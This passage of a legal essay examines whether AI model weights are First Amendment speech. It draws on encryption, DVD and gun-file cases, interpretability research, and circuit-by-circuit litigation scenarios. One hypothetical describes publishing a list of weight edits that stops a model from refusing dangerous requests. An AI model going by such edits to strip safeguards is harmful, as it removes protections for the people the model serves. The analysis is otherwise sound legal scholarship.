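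For some users, hosted access to a model also isn't equivalent to having its weights. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) presents open-weight models as a way to give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. A journalist may be unwilling to send confidential documents to an AI company, and someone who wants a model without the company's safeguards cannot get one from that company.

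The Supreme Court's decision in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which Barthold cites, helps these users. The Court struck down a federal law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. A user could argue that having to open an account and let a company see every question is a burden similar to returning the card. But the postal law applied only to political propaganda, whereas a ban on releasing weights could apply regardless of the model's output.

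The users' argument supports a right to some practical way of running models, but not necessarily a right to download the most capable one. It is strongest when a law leaves users no private way to run a model. It would cover image and music models as well as language models, since their users also create and receive expression, but it would give little protection to the weights that steer a self-driving car. And because the First Amendment restrains the government, users could not invoke it to make a developer publish weights that the developer would rather keep secret.

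### Publishing weights as a protest

Someone might also publish weights to show opposition to AI regulation. In a reply to Rozenshtein, the blogger Alec Muffett predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. A shirt could hold all of microgpt's weights in small print, but Llama 70B's would fill 140 million pages at 500 numbers per page.

A protester could therefore make the point by publishing a small sample of the weights that can't be run as a model. Publishing a complete working model might be a more powerful gesture, and Rozenshtein agrees that the First Amendment would apply to it. But he expects the government to win under the *O'Brien* test if it has an important reason for the restriction that is unrelated to the message. O'Brien's protest would have been less striking if he had burned a photocopy of his draft card, but the Supreme Court still upheld his conviction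 for burning the real one. The protest argument applies to any model, but it protects the release of a dangerous one only if the government's case for the restriction is weak.

### What regulation these arguments would allow

Paradis would let the government restrict the release of a language model if it had a compelling reason and drafted the law narrowly. He notes that laws restricting speech for national security sometimes survive strict scrutiny. He would also still apply the laws on trade secrets, copyright, libel and obscenity.

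He suggests that lawmakers could regulate dangerous algorithms more freely than weights. This may be less useful than it sounds, because what makes one model more dangerous than another usually lies in its weights. One general-purpose program can run many models, so banning it would affect harmless ones too.

CDT prefers penalties after publication to a licence requirement. It would let the government punish illegal uses of models and enforce civil rights law against companies that use them to choose tenants or employees. It thinks a licensing scheme would have a better chance if it included the safeguards missing in *Bernstein*. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Barthold would allow rules on cybersecurity, energy use and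 data handling. Ball prefers to regulate AI companies instead of individual models, with private auditors checking their safety practices under government supervision.

thezvi doubts that strong speech rights would leave people freer to use AI. If courts stopped the government from controlling what people do with a language model, he expects that it would try to prevent developers from training the most capable ones, or keep them away from anyone it could not control.

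## The case that model weights are not speech

Paradis compares model weights to photographs and recordings, which convey something from one person to another. His opponents say that weights don't do this, because people publish them so that others can run a model, whereas they publish source code partly to explain ideas to each other. If a court agreed with the opponents, a legislature could forbid the release of weights for any rational reason.

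### What people use weights for

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in April 2024 that model weights are not speech, in reply to civil liberties groups that had warned the Commerce Department against export controls on weights. He reads *Bernstein* as establishing only that a text can be speech even though it is code. He considers a piece of code speech if people use it much as they use ordinary language, equations or musical notation, and if what it expresses outweighs what it does. He admits that this is a spectrum with no clear dividing line, but places weights well towards the non-speech end.

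To show why, he printed the Python code for a toy model and then a list of weights. He wrote that anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't say what the numbers mean. Real models are much harder to interpret. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) prints the first ten of the roughly 70 billion weights in Meta's Llama 3 70B, and the first two are both 0.0005. Nobody argues about individual weights the way cryptographers could argue about a line of Snuffle.

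Rozenshtein compares weights to object code, which programmers rarely read, and says that courts have wisely avoided treating object code as speech. But *Corley* did treat the object code of DeCSS as speech. Still, few engineers, if any, can read weights the way experienced programmers can read object code.

His article is also inconsistent about whether weights do anything besides instruct a machine. Near the beginning he says they function "solely" as instructions, and later that they do so "primarily". The first claim would leave a publisher with nothing expressive to show a court, but the second would require a judge to weigh one use against another before deciding whether the First Amendment applies, which neither *Junger* nor *Corley* required. Trevino and Nikolich call weights "predominantly functional" and say that disseminating them is conduct, so their argument requires the same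 weighing. Even the Third Circuit, in the gun-file case, expressly excluded only *purely* functional code from First Amendment coverage.

### Who writes the numbers

Two months later, in Lawfare, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein added that weights have no human author, since nobody decides what any one of them should be. The three law professors applied a test that the Supreme Court used in 1974, which asks whether someone intends "to convey a particularized message" and whether viewers are likely to understand it. The student in that case, who had hung an American flag from a window with a peace symbol taped to it, passed the test. The professors argued that a developer who posts billions of numbers intends no such message and that nobody who opens the file will find one.

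The Court has since loosened the first half of this test. In the Boston parade case of 1995, it said that speech does not need a narrow, clear message to be protected, because such a rule would exclude Jackson Pollock's paintings. Photographs can also be speech, even though the photographer does not choose the value of each pixel. But paintings and photographs are made for people to look at, so they are weaker support for protecting a file that nobody looks at.

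The three professors expected developers to reply that a model's outputs carry the developers' message. They answered that developers build these models to say almost anything, including things that nobody at the company knows or believes. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about, or name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at the company disagrees. The writers of a story-driven video game, by contrast, plan its scenes to convey something to the player. The professors therefore regard a general-purpose model as a tool for making expression, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than expression itself. The rootworm example is persuasive about facts but less so about a model's values and manner, which developers now shape deliberately.

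They accept that there are limits on how the government could regulate models, and agree that a court would strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. They compare a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies, whereas a ban on burning only effigies of the governor would not be.

### Kerr's padlock

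Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes at length, objects to *Junger* with the example of someone who has designed a new padlock and wants to explain how it works. The designer could write a book about it, but a friend would learn more by handling the lock and taking it apart. In the Sixth Circuit's terms, the padlock is then the most efficient and precise way of communicating ideas about the padlock. The same is true of any other object or act. So if a thing is speech whenever it conveys information about itself, everything is speech, and the First Amendment no longer separates speech from conduct.

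Judge Newman reasoned in *Corley* that code, unlike a padlock, uses a notation that people can understand. This reasoning applies only weakly to model weights. People can read a number such as 0.0005, but they can't learn what the model does by reading its weights. They learn that by running the model and analyzing its internals, much as they would learn how a padlock works by using it and taking it apart.

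A court could treat a researcher's explanation of a published model as speech and the model itself as evidence for that explanation. This could hold even if, as the researcher might argue, people can learn something general from the model, such as how networks learn to add. The court could draw the same distinction for a padlock whose designer uses it to demonstrate a flaw in a whole class of locks.

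Kerr, however, was criticizing a decision about source code, which Rozenshtein wants to keep covered by the First Amendment. To do so, he must add that programmers write source code partly for one another. If researchers also began using weights to communicate with one another, Kerr's argument would give him no reason to treat weights and source code differently.

### Protecting algorithms but not weights

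In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered how the government might require approval before a developer releases a model. They concluded that the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms for training and running models, because engineers write them, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses. They thought it probably does not cover the weights, because nobody discusses trillions of individual numbers. Paradis takes nearly the opposite view.

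Their main illustration is a skyscraper. Its plans let architects, engineers and masons exchange ideas, and its appearance adds something to the city, but they say the First Amendment does not protect its functional parts, such as the lift shafts, fire exits and foundations. However, a city that wants more fire exits regulates the building and has no need to stop anyone from publishing the drawings, so the example supports a ban on releasing weights only if weights are more like the building than the drawings. This comparison has some merit, since a person who downloads the weights has the finished model and needs only an ordinary program to run it.

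Mark and Scher also read *Bernstein* as holding that object code is not expressive, a question the panel left open.

Their distinction would help a government worried about particular models. Karpathy's Python code would stay free to publish, while officials could restrict the weights of a model that helps people build weapons. The distinction would be less useful against a published training method that lets many people produce dangerous weights.

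### What researchers can read from weights

All these writers assume, to some extent, that people can't read weights. In June 2024 the three professors pointed out that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin to understand one medium-sized model. Researchers have learned a lot about reading weights since then.

In some of the new work, researchers give a network's raw weights to an AI. In November 2026 four MIT researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and alter networks directly (Franzen 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). Given the weights of a small game-playing network, Astra named the game. It also wrote such networks from scratch, an exception to the rule that only training produces weights. Other researchers repeated the game-naming result with Astra and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Can an LLM Actually Reason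 and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested this kind of reading without any tools and concluded that the language model had found genuine structure. In a network that sorts photographs, for example, the model found the pattern of positive and negative weights that separates vehicles from animals.

The result that drew the most attention is weaker evidence. Astra changed about 128,000 of the 800 million weights (0.016%) in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and the model's score on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. But the unedited model had been repeating itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems, and it already scores between 44% and 52% with its long-form reasoning switched off, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). On a Google model that rarely gets stuck, Astra's best edit raised the score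 only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) also notes that Astra edited the language models by writing code and repeatedly testing the results, not by reading alone.

Researchers have learned about larger models mostly by running them. They often study a model's neurons, each of which uses some of the weights to combine its inputs into a single number, its activation. In 2023, OpenAI researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined, even by their most generous measure. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, meaning a neuron's strongly positive or strongly negative activations, have one main function, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do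 it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, checked such explanations on a related model. AI agents briefly described what each neuron does, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text. Such tests matter because Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that common methods can produce plausible explanations even for a network with random weights. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that it is unclear how well the results carry over to private models with unpublished designs.

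Identifying what most neurons respond to falls far short of explaining a whole model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had moved away from its goal of fully understanding how models work, which had proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months, including tools that monitor activations as a model runs.

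*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, into words. The tool uses two copies of a model. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the list from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the original. The descriptions can be very informative, but activations change with every prompt and exist only during a run, so a person who reads the descriptions is not reading the published file of weights.

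Rozenshtein's claim about the skilled engineer therefore still holds for large models, though less securely than in 2024. He had allowed that "sophisticated computational analysis" might reveal something. Paradis could reply that a CD also needs a machine to decode it. But a CD player recovers a song that musicians recorded for listeners, while interpretability researchers are looking for structure that nobody put there for them to find. A core of rock does not become speech because a geologist can work out a valley's history from it. Better tools could greatly weaken the argument that weights are not speech because nobody can read them, but would have little effect on an argument based on what people use weights for.

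### Editing, merging and comparing models

Researchers also build on one another's weights. They fine-tune published models, and they merge two versions of a model by averaging the corresponding weights, so 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.6. They can also transfer the changes made by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on French moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the change is 0.03. Adding the changes for all the weights to another copy of the original model may give it some of the same ability in French.

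Programmers who exchange changes to source code can read the altered lines and object to them. Differences between weights, however, are "not generally interpretable", as Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words, and the descriptions were accurate in two small demonstrations. A colleague who receives such a description could learn from the words without studying the numbers.

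Weights may be more like the strains of mice that biologists send each other. Recipients cross a strain with others, alter it and use it to check published results. This is valuable to science, but few people would call a mouse a statement by the laboratory that bred it, since the laboratory makes its statement in a paper. On this view the government could restrict the release of a dangerous model without restricting papers about it, though other researchers would find those papers harder to check. The *Bernstein* panel did count testing by colleagues in favour of treating source code as speech, but those colleagues could also read the code.

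The argument that weights are not speech is weaker for a small, deliberate edit. Suppose a researcher finds that changing 300 particular weights stops a model from refusing dangerous requests, and publishes the list with an explanation. Other researchers can see from the list which parts of the network control refusals, so it resembles a table in a scientific paper. The publisher would have a fair claim to First Amendment coverage for the list, even though anyone who already has the model could use it to remove the model's safeguards. That would not make the model's billions of other weights speech.

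### Whether weights are scientific data

Rozenshtein himself raises the objection that the First Amendment may well cover the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer as scientific data, even though that output is about as unreadable as a list of weights. Weights are also, in a sense, a highly compressed version of the text that a model learned from. He answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe some underlying reality.

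That answer works well for a chatbot, but some scientific files have both uses. The genetic sequence of a virus describes the virus, and a laboratory can also send the file to a machine that makes DNA. If scientists use such sequences mainly for research, Rozenshtein's test would cover the sequence of a deadly virus and exclude the weights of a harmless chatbot. Because the test sorts files by how people use them, some of the files it covers will be dangerous. The test is still consistent, because the government may restrict speech that the First Amendment covers.

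The main use also differs from one model to another. Students download microgpt's weights to learn how a language model works, and few people need what the model does, which is invent first names. Those weights have a reasonable claim to be speech under Rozenshtein's own test, much stronger than that of a frontier model that thousands of businesses want to run. His conclusion allows for this difference, since he says only that courts should not *presume* that distributing weights is protected.

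A government relying on his argument would need evidence of how people use the weights it wants to restrict. Judge Nelson had no such evidence when he made a similar claim about encryption code in *Bernstein*.

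## What the cases bind courts to, and how a weights case would go in each circuit

No appeals court has ruled on whether model weights are speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided when the First Amendment covers code. The rulings on encryption, DVDs and 3D-printed gun files bind fewer courts, on fewer points, than people who cite them tend to suggest.

### What each case settled

| Case | Court and stage | Holding | Assumed, conceded or left open | Status in December 2026 | Courts bound |
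|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (1996) | Trial court, Washington, D.C.; judgment without trial | Government could restrict export of a disk of encryption code | Judge assumed that source code is speech | Appeals court sent it back in 1997 without a speech ruling | None |
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Ninth Circuit; appeal from judgment without trial | Encryption source code is expression; the licensing scheme was a prior restraint | Object code left open | Withdrawn | None |
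| *Junger* (2000) | Sixth Circuit; appeal from judgment without trial | First Amendment covers source code | Validity of the export rules left open | In force; sent back, with no later ruling on the rules | Federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| *Vartuli* (2000) | Second Circuit; appeal from final judgment | Trading software sold for automatic use was not speech | The same software might be speech if published as commentary | In force | Federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |
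| *Corley* (2001) | Second Circuit; appeal after trial | First Amendment covers source and object code; the ban on posting DeCSS is valid | Nobody disputed that experienced programmers read object code | In force | Federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |
| *Defense Distributed v. State* (2016) | Fifth Circuit; request for a temporary order | Trial judge could refuse the order | Whether the files are speech left open | In force; the suit settled in 2018 | Federal courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, on temporary orders only |
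| *Green* (2022, 2024) | D.C. Circuit; request for a temporary order, then dismissal | The copyright statute is content-neutral and stands as a whole | Government conceded coverage in 2022 | In force | Federal trial court in Washington, D.C. |
| *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General* (2026) | Third Circuit; dismissal on the complaint | First Amendment covers code only if the challenger shows an expressive use | Level of scrutiny and validity of the law left open | In force; petition pending | Federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania |
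| *CTRLPew v. Chiu* (2026) | Trial court, Florida; request for a temporary order | Third Circuit's factors apply; the pleadings had too few facts | Whether the files are speech left open | Plaintiffs filed a new complaint in May | None |

Only the Second, Third and Sixth Circuits, which include ten states, each have a binding ruling on whether the First Amendment covers code. California, where several leading AI developers are headquartered, is outside these circuits.

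These rulings settle less than their wording suggests. *Corley* upheld one copyright statute on evidence about DVDs. A trial judge in New York has to follow its reasoning about function, but would need new evidence to decide whether a ban on weights goes too far. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit endorsed intermediate scrutiny, but it also wrote that "before any level of judicial scrutiny can be applied", Junger had to be in a position to challenge the amended rules on their face. Later judges are bound only by the reasoning a court needed for its decision, so a government lawyer could argue that the remark about intermediate scrutiny isn't binding. The Third Circuit's test is binding, but the panel applied it to a complaint with very few facts, so publishers still don't know how it applies to a properly described file.

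State courts don't have to follow any federal appeals court on a constitutional question, and a state's ban on publishing weights could reach a state judge first, as has already happened with gun files. California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney are suing CTRLPEW, a Florida company that publishes and links to gun designs, in a San Francisco state court, according to CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in its own federal suit against them. California judges must follow their state supreme court's ruling in a DVD trade-secret case, *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), which accepted that the First Amendment covers DeCSS and then held that an order against posting it was content-neutral.

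### A ban on publishing weights

Suppose Congress makes it a crime to publish the weights of the most capable language models because it fears criminals will use them to break into computer networks. A developer wants to post the weights of such a model, the Python code that trained it, and a paper describing the method and results. The statute restricts only the weights.

The developer sues before posting anything. It has to show that it plans to publish and that prosecution is a credible threat. This shouldn't be difficult when a criminal statute plainly applies to the release, though Bernstein failed at this step in 2003. The paper and the code aren't restricted, so the developer can't sue over them, but it can use both as evidence of why it wants to release the weights.

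### In the Second Circuit

The developer would have to persuade a judge in New York that weights convey information to people. *Corley* helps because it extended the First Amendment to object code. But the defendant in that case could show that experienced programmers read object code, and the developer can't show that anyone reads billions of weights. The developer would do better to describe what researchers discover when they examine the file with software, and to argue that the file still conveys information to a person.

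The government would respond by citing *Vartuli*, the trading-software case. That ruling depended heavily on the seller's advertisements, so the government would look at how the developer describes its release. A download page that advertises a working assistant in ten minutes and never mentions research would help the government.

The judge might avoid this dispute by assuming that the First Amendment applies, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*. *Corley* is clearer on the level of scrutiny. The statute is content-neutral, and therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny, because Congress restricted the weights for what they enable a computer to do, regardless of any opinions in the model's output.

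The government must then justify the ban. It would need evidence that this model would help attackers more than the models they can already download. Since *McCullen*, it must also show that measures burdening much less speech, such as letting the developer give the weights to vetted researchers, would not work. The developer's freedom to publish the paper and the training code would help the government's case, because the developer could still explain everything it had learned.

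The government would probably win, but not on an early motion to dismiss. In *Green*, the claims about the plaintiffs' own projects survived the government's first such motion. The developer's best chance would be to prove that equally capable weights are already public. That might not be enough, because the Second Circuit upheld the order against Corley even though hundreds of other sites had posted DeCSS.

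### In the Third Circuit

Under the Third Circuit's rule, the challenger has to show that the particular use of code the law burdens is expressive, so a developer suing in Philadelphia could lose before the government offers any evidence.

The complaint would therefore need to address the weights, the code and the paper separately. A developer that described "the release" as one expressive package would repeat Defense Distributed's mistake. The paper may contain many ideas, but Congress has not burdened anyone's use of it.

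The developer could then address the court's five factors with facts about the weights. Weights are neither source code nor object code, but that need not defeat the claim, since the court recognised that gun designs may not fit that distinction either. To show how people use the weights, the complaint should name laboratories that plan to study them and describe the planned work. One laboratory might test the paper's claim that a certain kind of training text makes the model less likely to deceive its users. These laboratories are also the human audience for the weights. On the purpose factor, the developer should admit that most people who download the weights will only run the model, and add that it is also publishing them so that others can check its results.

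The hardest factor to satisfy is what the weights communicate. An allegation that they "embody knowledge" is the sort of general statement that Judge Krause disregarded. The developer should identify something a researcher can learn from the weights but not from the paper, such as which parts of the network produce a particular behaviour.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss the case must take these facts as true. Krause excluded only purely functional code from First Amendment protection, so a complaint this specific would probably survive, unless later judges read her opinion as letting them weigh a small expressive use against a large functional one. If the complaint fails, the government needs only a rational reason for the ban, and it plainly has one.

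If the complaint survives, the judge will have no Third Circuit ruling on which level of scrutiny applies to code. The judge would probably choose intermediate scrutiny, because the Second, Sixth and D.C. Circuits have all used or endorsed it. The rest of the case would then go much as it would in New York.

### In the Sixth Circuit

In Ohio the developer might not have to show how anyone uses these particular weights, because *Junger* extended the First Amendment to source code as a class. The training code qualifies under that rule without further proof, but the statute doesn't restrict it.

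For the weights, the developer would need to extend *Junger* from programming languages to numbers that nobody wrote. It would plead that machine-learning researchers share weights much as programmers share source code. The government would reply that the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score because trained people can read both, and that nobody can be trained to read a large model's weights. A judge could accept either argument without contradicting *Junger*.

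If the developer wins that argument, the government has to show that the harm it fears is real and that the ban would reduce it directly and materially. The record in *Junger* didn't settle that question, so officials would need more than a general warning about cyberattacks. Test results showing that the model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software would probably be enough to uphold the ban. Without such evidence, the developer would have a better chance in Ohio than in Pennsylvania, because it could challenge the government's evidence without first proving who reads the weights.

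### The paper, the training code and the record

Suppose Congress amends the statute to forbid publishing the paper and the training code too. The paper is scientific prose, and a law that banned it for its content would face strict scrutiny in any circuit. Officials have tended to avoid litigating such bans, as they did with Bernstein's paper and Green's book.

The training code is source code, which other engineers read to see how a model was built. Under *Corley* and *Junger*, the First Amendment covers it, and in the Third Circuit the developer could identify the code's readers in a paragraph. The government could still restrict the code for what it does, but would have trouble showing that a ban was necessary, because the code produces a dangerous model only for someone who also has the data and enormous computing power. The weights, by contrast, are the finished model.

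The amendment would therefore make the statute easier to attack. A legislature that restricts only weights can say it has left the developer free to publish its ideas. Publishing the paper, code and weights together helps the developer somewhat, because the paper and code are evidence that it wants to explain its work, but they don't turn the weights into speech.

Evidence has decided more of these cases than the argument that code is speech. Bernstein won with statements from cryptographers. Defense Distributed lost because it presented too few facts about its own files. In *Green*, Huang lost even though the government had conceded that the First Amendment applied.

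After a federal judge in Florida refused CTRLPEW temporary relief in February 2026, the company filed a replacement complaint on 1 May that addresses nearly every one of the Third Circuit's factors. The company says that its design files contain no printer commands, that a user has to use other software to create a separate file of instructions, and that California's own lawyers drew this distinction in their court papers. It also says that most users open the models on a screen, rotate them, compare designs and look for hidden jokes. One plaintiff, Trey Bickley, joined the suit mainly as someone who views and studies the files.

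The complaint also describes a pistol frame called the Joshie Woshie 9. The designer decorated it with an anime-style portrait of Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's governor, and the words "Cereal Number 1", a joke about Shapiro's position on serial numbers for guns. The decoration is obviously political, but it may not help much, because the designer could remove it and still have a working pistol frame. Newman made a similar point in *Corley* about slogans on skeleton keys. The same reasoning would apply to a developer who added a manifesto to a weights file.

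Bickley's part in the suit is a better template for a weights case because it concerns what a person learns from the file itself. A developer could sue together with a researcher who needs the weights and can testify about what the hosted version of the model would not reveal. CTRLPEW also acknowledges that two of its fellow plaintiffs use the designs to make or repair guns, which is sensible because a judge will not believe that nobody uses the files to make guns, or the weights to run the model.

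### Where the question is open

A developer challenging a federal ban can normally sue either where it has its headquarters or in Washington, D.C. A San Francisco company's case would be in the Ninth or D.C. Circuit, even if the company is incorporated in Delaware. Neither circuit has a binding ruling that the First Amendment covers code.

A Ninth Circuit panel could rule either way in a weights case. Judges in the circuit may adopt the reasoning of the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, but they don't have to. In *United States v. Elcom* (2002), a federal trial judge in San Jose treated a program as speech and upheld the copyright statute under intermediate scrutiny, though a trial ruling binds no other judge. The government would cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 Ninth Circuit decision that the Third Circuit relied on in the gun-file case. The judges there said that an aeronautical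 chart, like a compass, resembled a physical product. But the case was about a book on mushrooms, so the comment on charts was not necessary to the result.

In the D.C. Circuit, the later steps of the analysis are more settled than the first, which is whether the First Amendment applies at all. The government conceded coverage in *Green* but could contest it for weights. It could point out that the court's remark about other circuits agreeing that code is speech was not a holding, and that in 2024 the court described the copyright statute as regulating conduct. If the developer established coverage, *Green* would strongly support intermediate scrutiny.

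The Fifth Circuit has not decided whether gun files are speech, but its 2016 ruling would make it hard for a developer to get permission to publish weights while its suit continued. Developers in a dispute with another state may still want to sue in Texas. In 2020, according to Defense Distributed, the Fifth Circuit let the company sue New Jersey's attorney general in Texas because he had aimed his enforcement at a Texas publisher. An AI developer in Austin could try the same if another state threatened it over weights. The case might not stay in Texas, though. A Texas judge later transferred Defense Distributed's claims to New Jersey, and the courts there kept them.

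### What the Supreme Court could do with the petition

On 2 December 2026, the Supreme Court's docket showed no new conference date for Defense Distributed's petition, No. 26-184. For a petition by the gun maker Daniel Defense, the conference was 39 days after the brief opposing review (Supreme Court, 2026). The same interval would put Defense Distributed's conference in early January, and the first conference of 2027 is on 8 January (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *SCOTUS Gun Watch 12/7/2026*, 2026). If the Court accepts a case by mid-January, it usually hears it in the same term and decides it by early summer. If it accepts this one later, a decision might not come until 2028.

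If the Supreme Court declines the case, a developer in Pennsylvania will still have to plead an expressive use, while one in Ohio can still rely on *Junger*. The denial will end Defense Distributed's suit without setting a precedent. The Court also turned down the company's earlier petition from the Fifth Circuit, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*, but the same question came back. It could return again through the Florida case, where the plaintiffs have described their files in far more detail.

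The justices could also postpone the decision for months by asking the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, for an opinion. The administration would then have to say when it thinks the First Amendment covers code, and lawyers in a later dispute over weights would quote its answer.

The Court might instead take the case only to decide where it belongs. Defense Distributed put that question first in its petition. The Fifth Circuit had ruled the transfer to New Jersey unlawful, and the company argues that the New Jersey court therefore had to send the case back. If the company won on that ground, the Court would probably set aside the Third Circuit's judgment and return the case to Texas. The five factors would then no longer be binding, even though the Court had not decided whether code is speech, and the Fifth Circuit might have to answer the question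 it avoided in 2016.

If the Court took up the speech question and approved the Third Circuit's test, *Junger*'s rule for source code would no longer be good law, and developers everywhere would have to plead facts about how people use their weights. If a developer had no such facts, Congress could ban the model's release without proving that the model was dangerous. The justices might instead uphold the dismissal on the narrower ground that this complaint was too vague under any test. Developers would then know to write better complaints, but the circuits would still disagree.

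A ruling for Defense Distributed on the speech question would help developers more with training code than with weights. The company asks the Court to hold that the First Amendment covers *communicative* code "without more". Training code would easily qualify, and a state that wanted to ban it would have to justify the ban with evidence. The government would argue that weights are not communicative, and the developer would need much the same evidence that the Third Circuit demands now. But the developer might be able to present that evidence after a judge had refused to dismiss the case, which would still be a real advantage in explaining a new kind of file.

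## When instructions lose free speech protection

A developer could persuade a court that model weights are speech and still have no First Amendment defence. Federal appeals courts have long held that a person who gives instructions to criminals can be guilty of helping with the crime, whether the instructions come in a lecture, a book or a computer program. Because these rulings depend heavily on what the person intended or knew, they would support action against someone who builds a model for a particular crime but offer little support for a ban on releasing general-purpose models.

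### Advocating a crime and explaining how to commit it

Defendants in these cases usually rely on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had said at a rally that "there might have to be some revengeance taken". The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Under this test the government could rarely punish anyone for publishing instructions, because people who buy a manual may not use it for months, if ever.

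Appeals courts have mostly applied the test only to advocacy, and the tax cases show how they distinguish advocacy from direct help. A jury convicted a man named Freeman, who had held seminars protesting the tax laws, on fourteen counts of helping other people file false returns. The trial judge had told the jury that free speech was not an issue. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, held that this was wrong for twelve of the counts, because there was evidence that Freeman had only criticised the tax laws in general terms. On the other two, Freeman had directly helped people prepare and check false returns, and Kennedy allowed no free speech defence. The IRS (2006) cites the decision when it says that the First Amendment generally protects statements about the tax laws.

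Judge Michael Luttig of the Fourth Circuit reviewed many cases about instructions for committing crimes in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997). One defendant, Kelley, had told a meeting how to fill in false tax forms and handed out the forms. His group's sincere belief that taxing wages was unconstitutional did not help him. Another, Barnett, had sold mail-order instructions for making illegal drugs to customers he never met. The Ninth Circuit held in 1982 that the First Amendment gave him no automatic defence, although it was ruling on a police search, not a conviction.

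Luttig traced the principle to a 1949 Supreme Court decision about unlawful picketing, which denied protection to speech that forms "an integral part" of a crime. The Ninth Circuit later applied the principle to tax fraud, according to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Meredith* (2012).

### The bookmakers' program

The Ninth Circuit had already applied this reasoning to software in *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990). Martin Mendelsohn and Robert Bentsen sold the Sports Office Accounting Program (SOAP), which recorded bets, tracked customers' balances, calculated changing odds and let the operator quickly erase all the records. They knew that most of their customers used it for illegal bookmaking, though they had also tried without success to sell it to legal bookmakers. They mailed a disk from Las Vegas to an undercover policeman posing as a California bookmaker, and Bentsen demonstrated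 the program to him. Their advertisements promised unlimited help by telephone. A jury convicted both men under a federal law against knowingly sending betting equipment across state lines.

The two men compared SOAP to an instruction manual for a computer and argued that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on the *Brandenburg* test. Judge William Canby disagreed. He wrote that the question was whether the program was *protected* speech, so he didn't need to decide whether it was speech. He found the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity" to keep any protection.

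The defendants also relied on *United States v. Dahlstrom*, a 1983 decision by Judge Arthur Alarcon that overturned the convictions of people involved with legally doubtful tax shelters. Canby replied that the defendant there had taught seminars on setting up the shelters but had not set them up himself. Mendelsohn and Bentsen had supplied a working program for an activity they knew to be illegal.

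Canby accepted that the First Amendment might protect a program in other circumstances, but a defendant would need some evidence that the speech was informational and had no immediate connection to a specific crime. One objection was that bookmakers also use pencils and coffeemakers, which Congress can't have meant to ban. Canby answered that SOAP was much more narrowly aimed at bookmaking, and that its few legal uses, if it had any, did not excuse its main use.

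*Mendelsohn* still binds federal courts in California, unlike the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion. A judge there could follow *Mendelsohn* and rule against the seller of a criminal program without deciding whether code is speech.

### The murder manual

*Rice* began with three murders in Maryland in March 1993. Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's ex-wife and their disabled eight-year-old son, so that Horn would receive $2 million held in trust for the boy. Perry also killed the boy's nurse. Perry had ordered *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual on contract killing, from the mail-order publisher Paladin more than a year earlier, and he followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

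Paladin asked the trial judge to end the case on First Amendment grounds. For the purposes of that request, it conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders, and that it had assisted Perry. The families conceded that Paladin also marketed the book to novelists, police officers, criminologists and people who enjoy reading about crime. Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies and knew nothing of Perry's plans.

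According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the trial judge ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg* because nothing in the book told anyone to kill immediately and Perry had waited a year.

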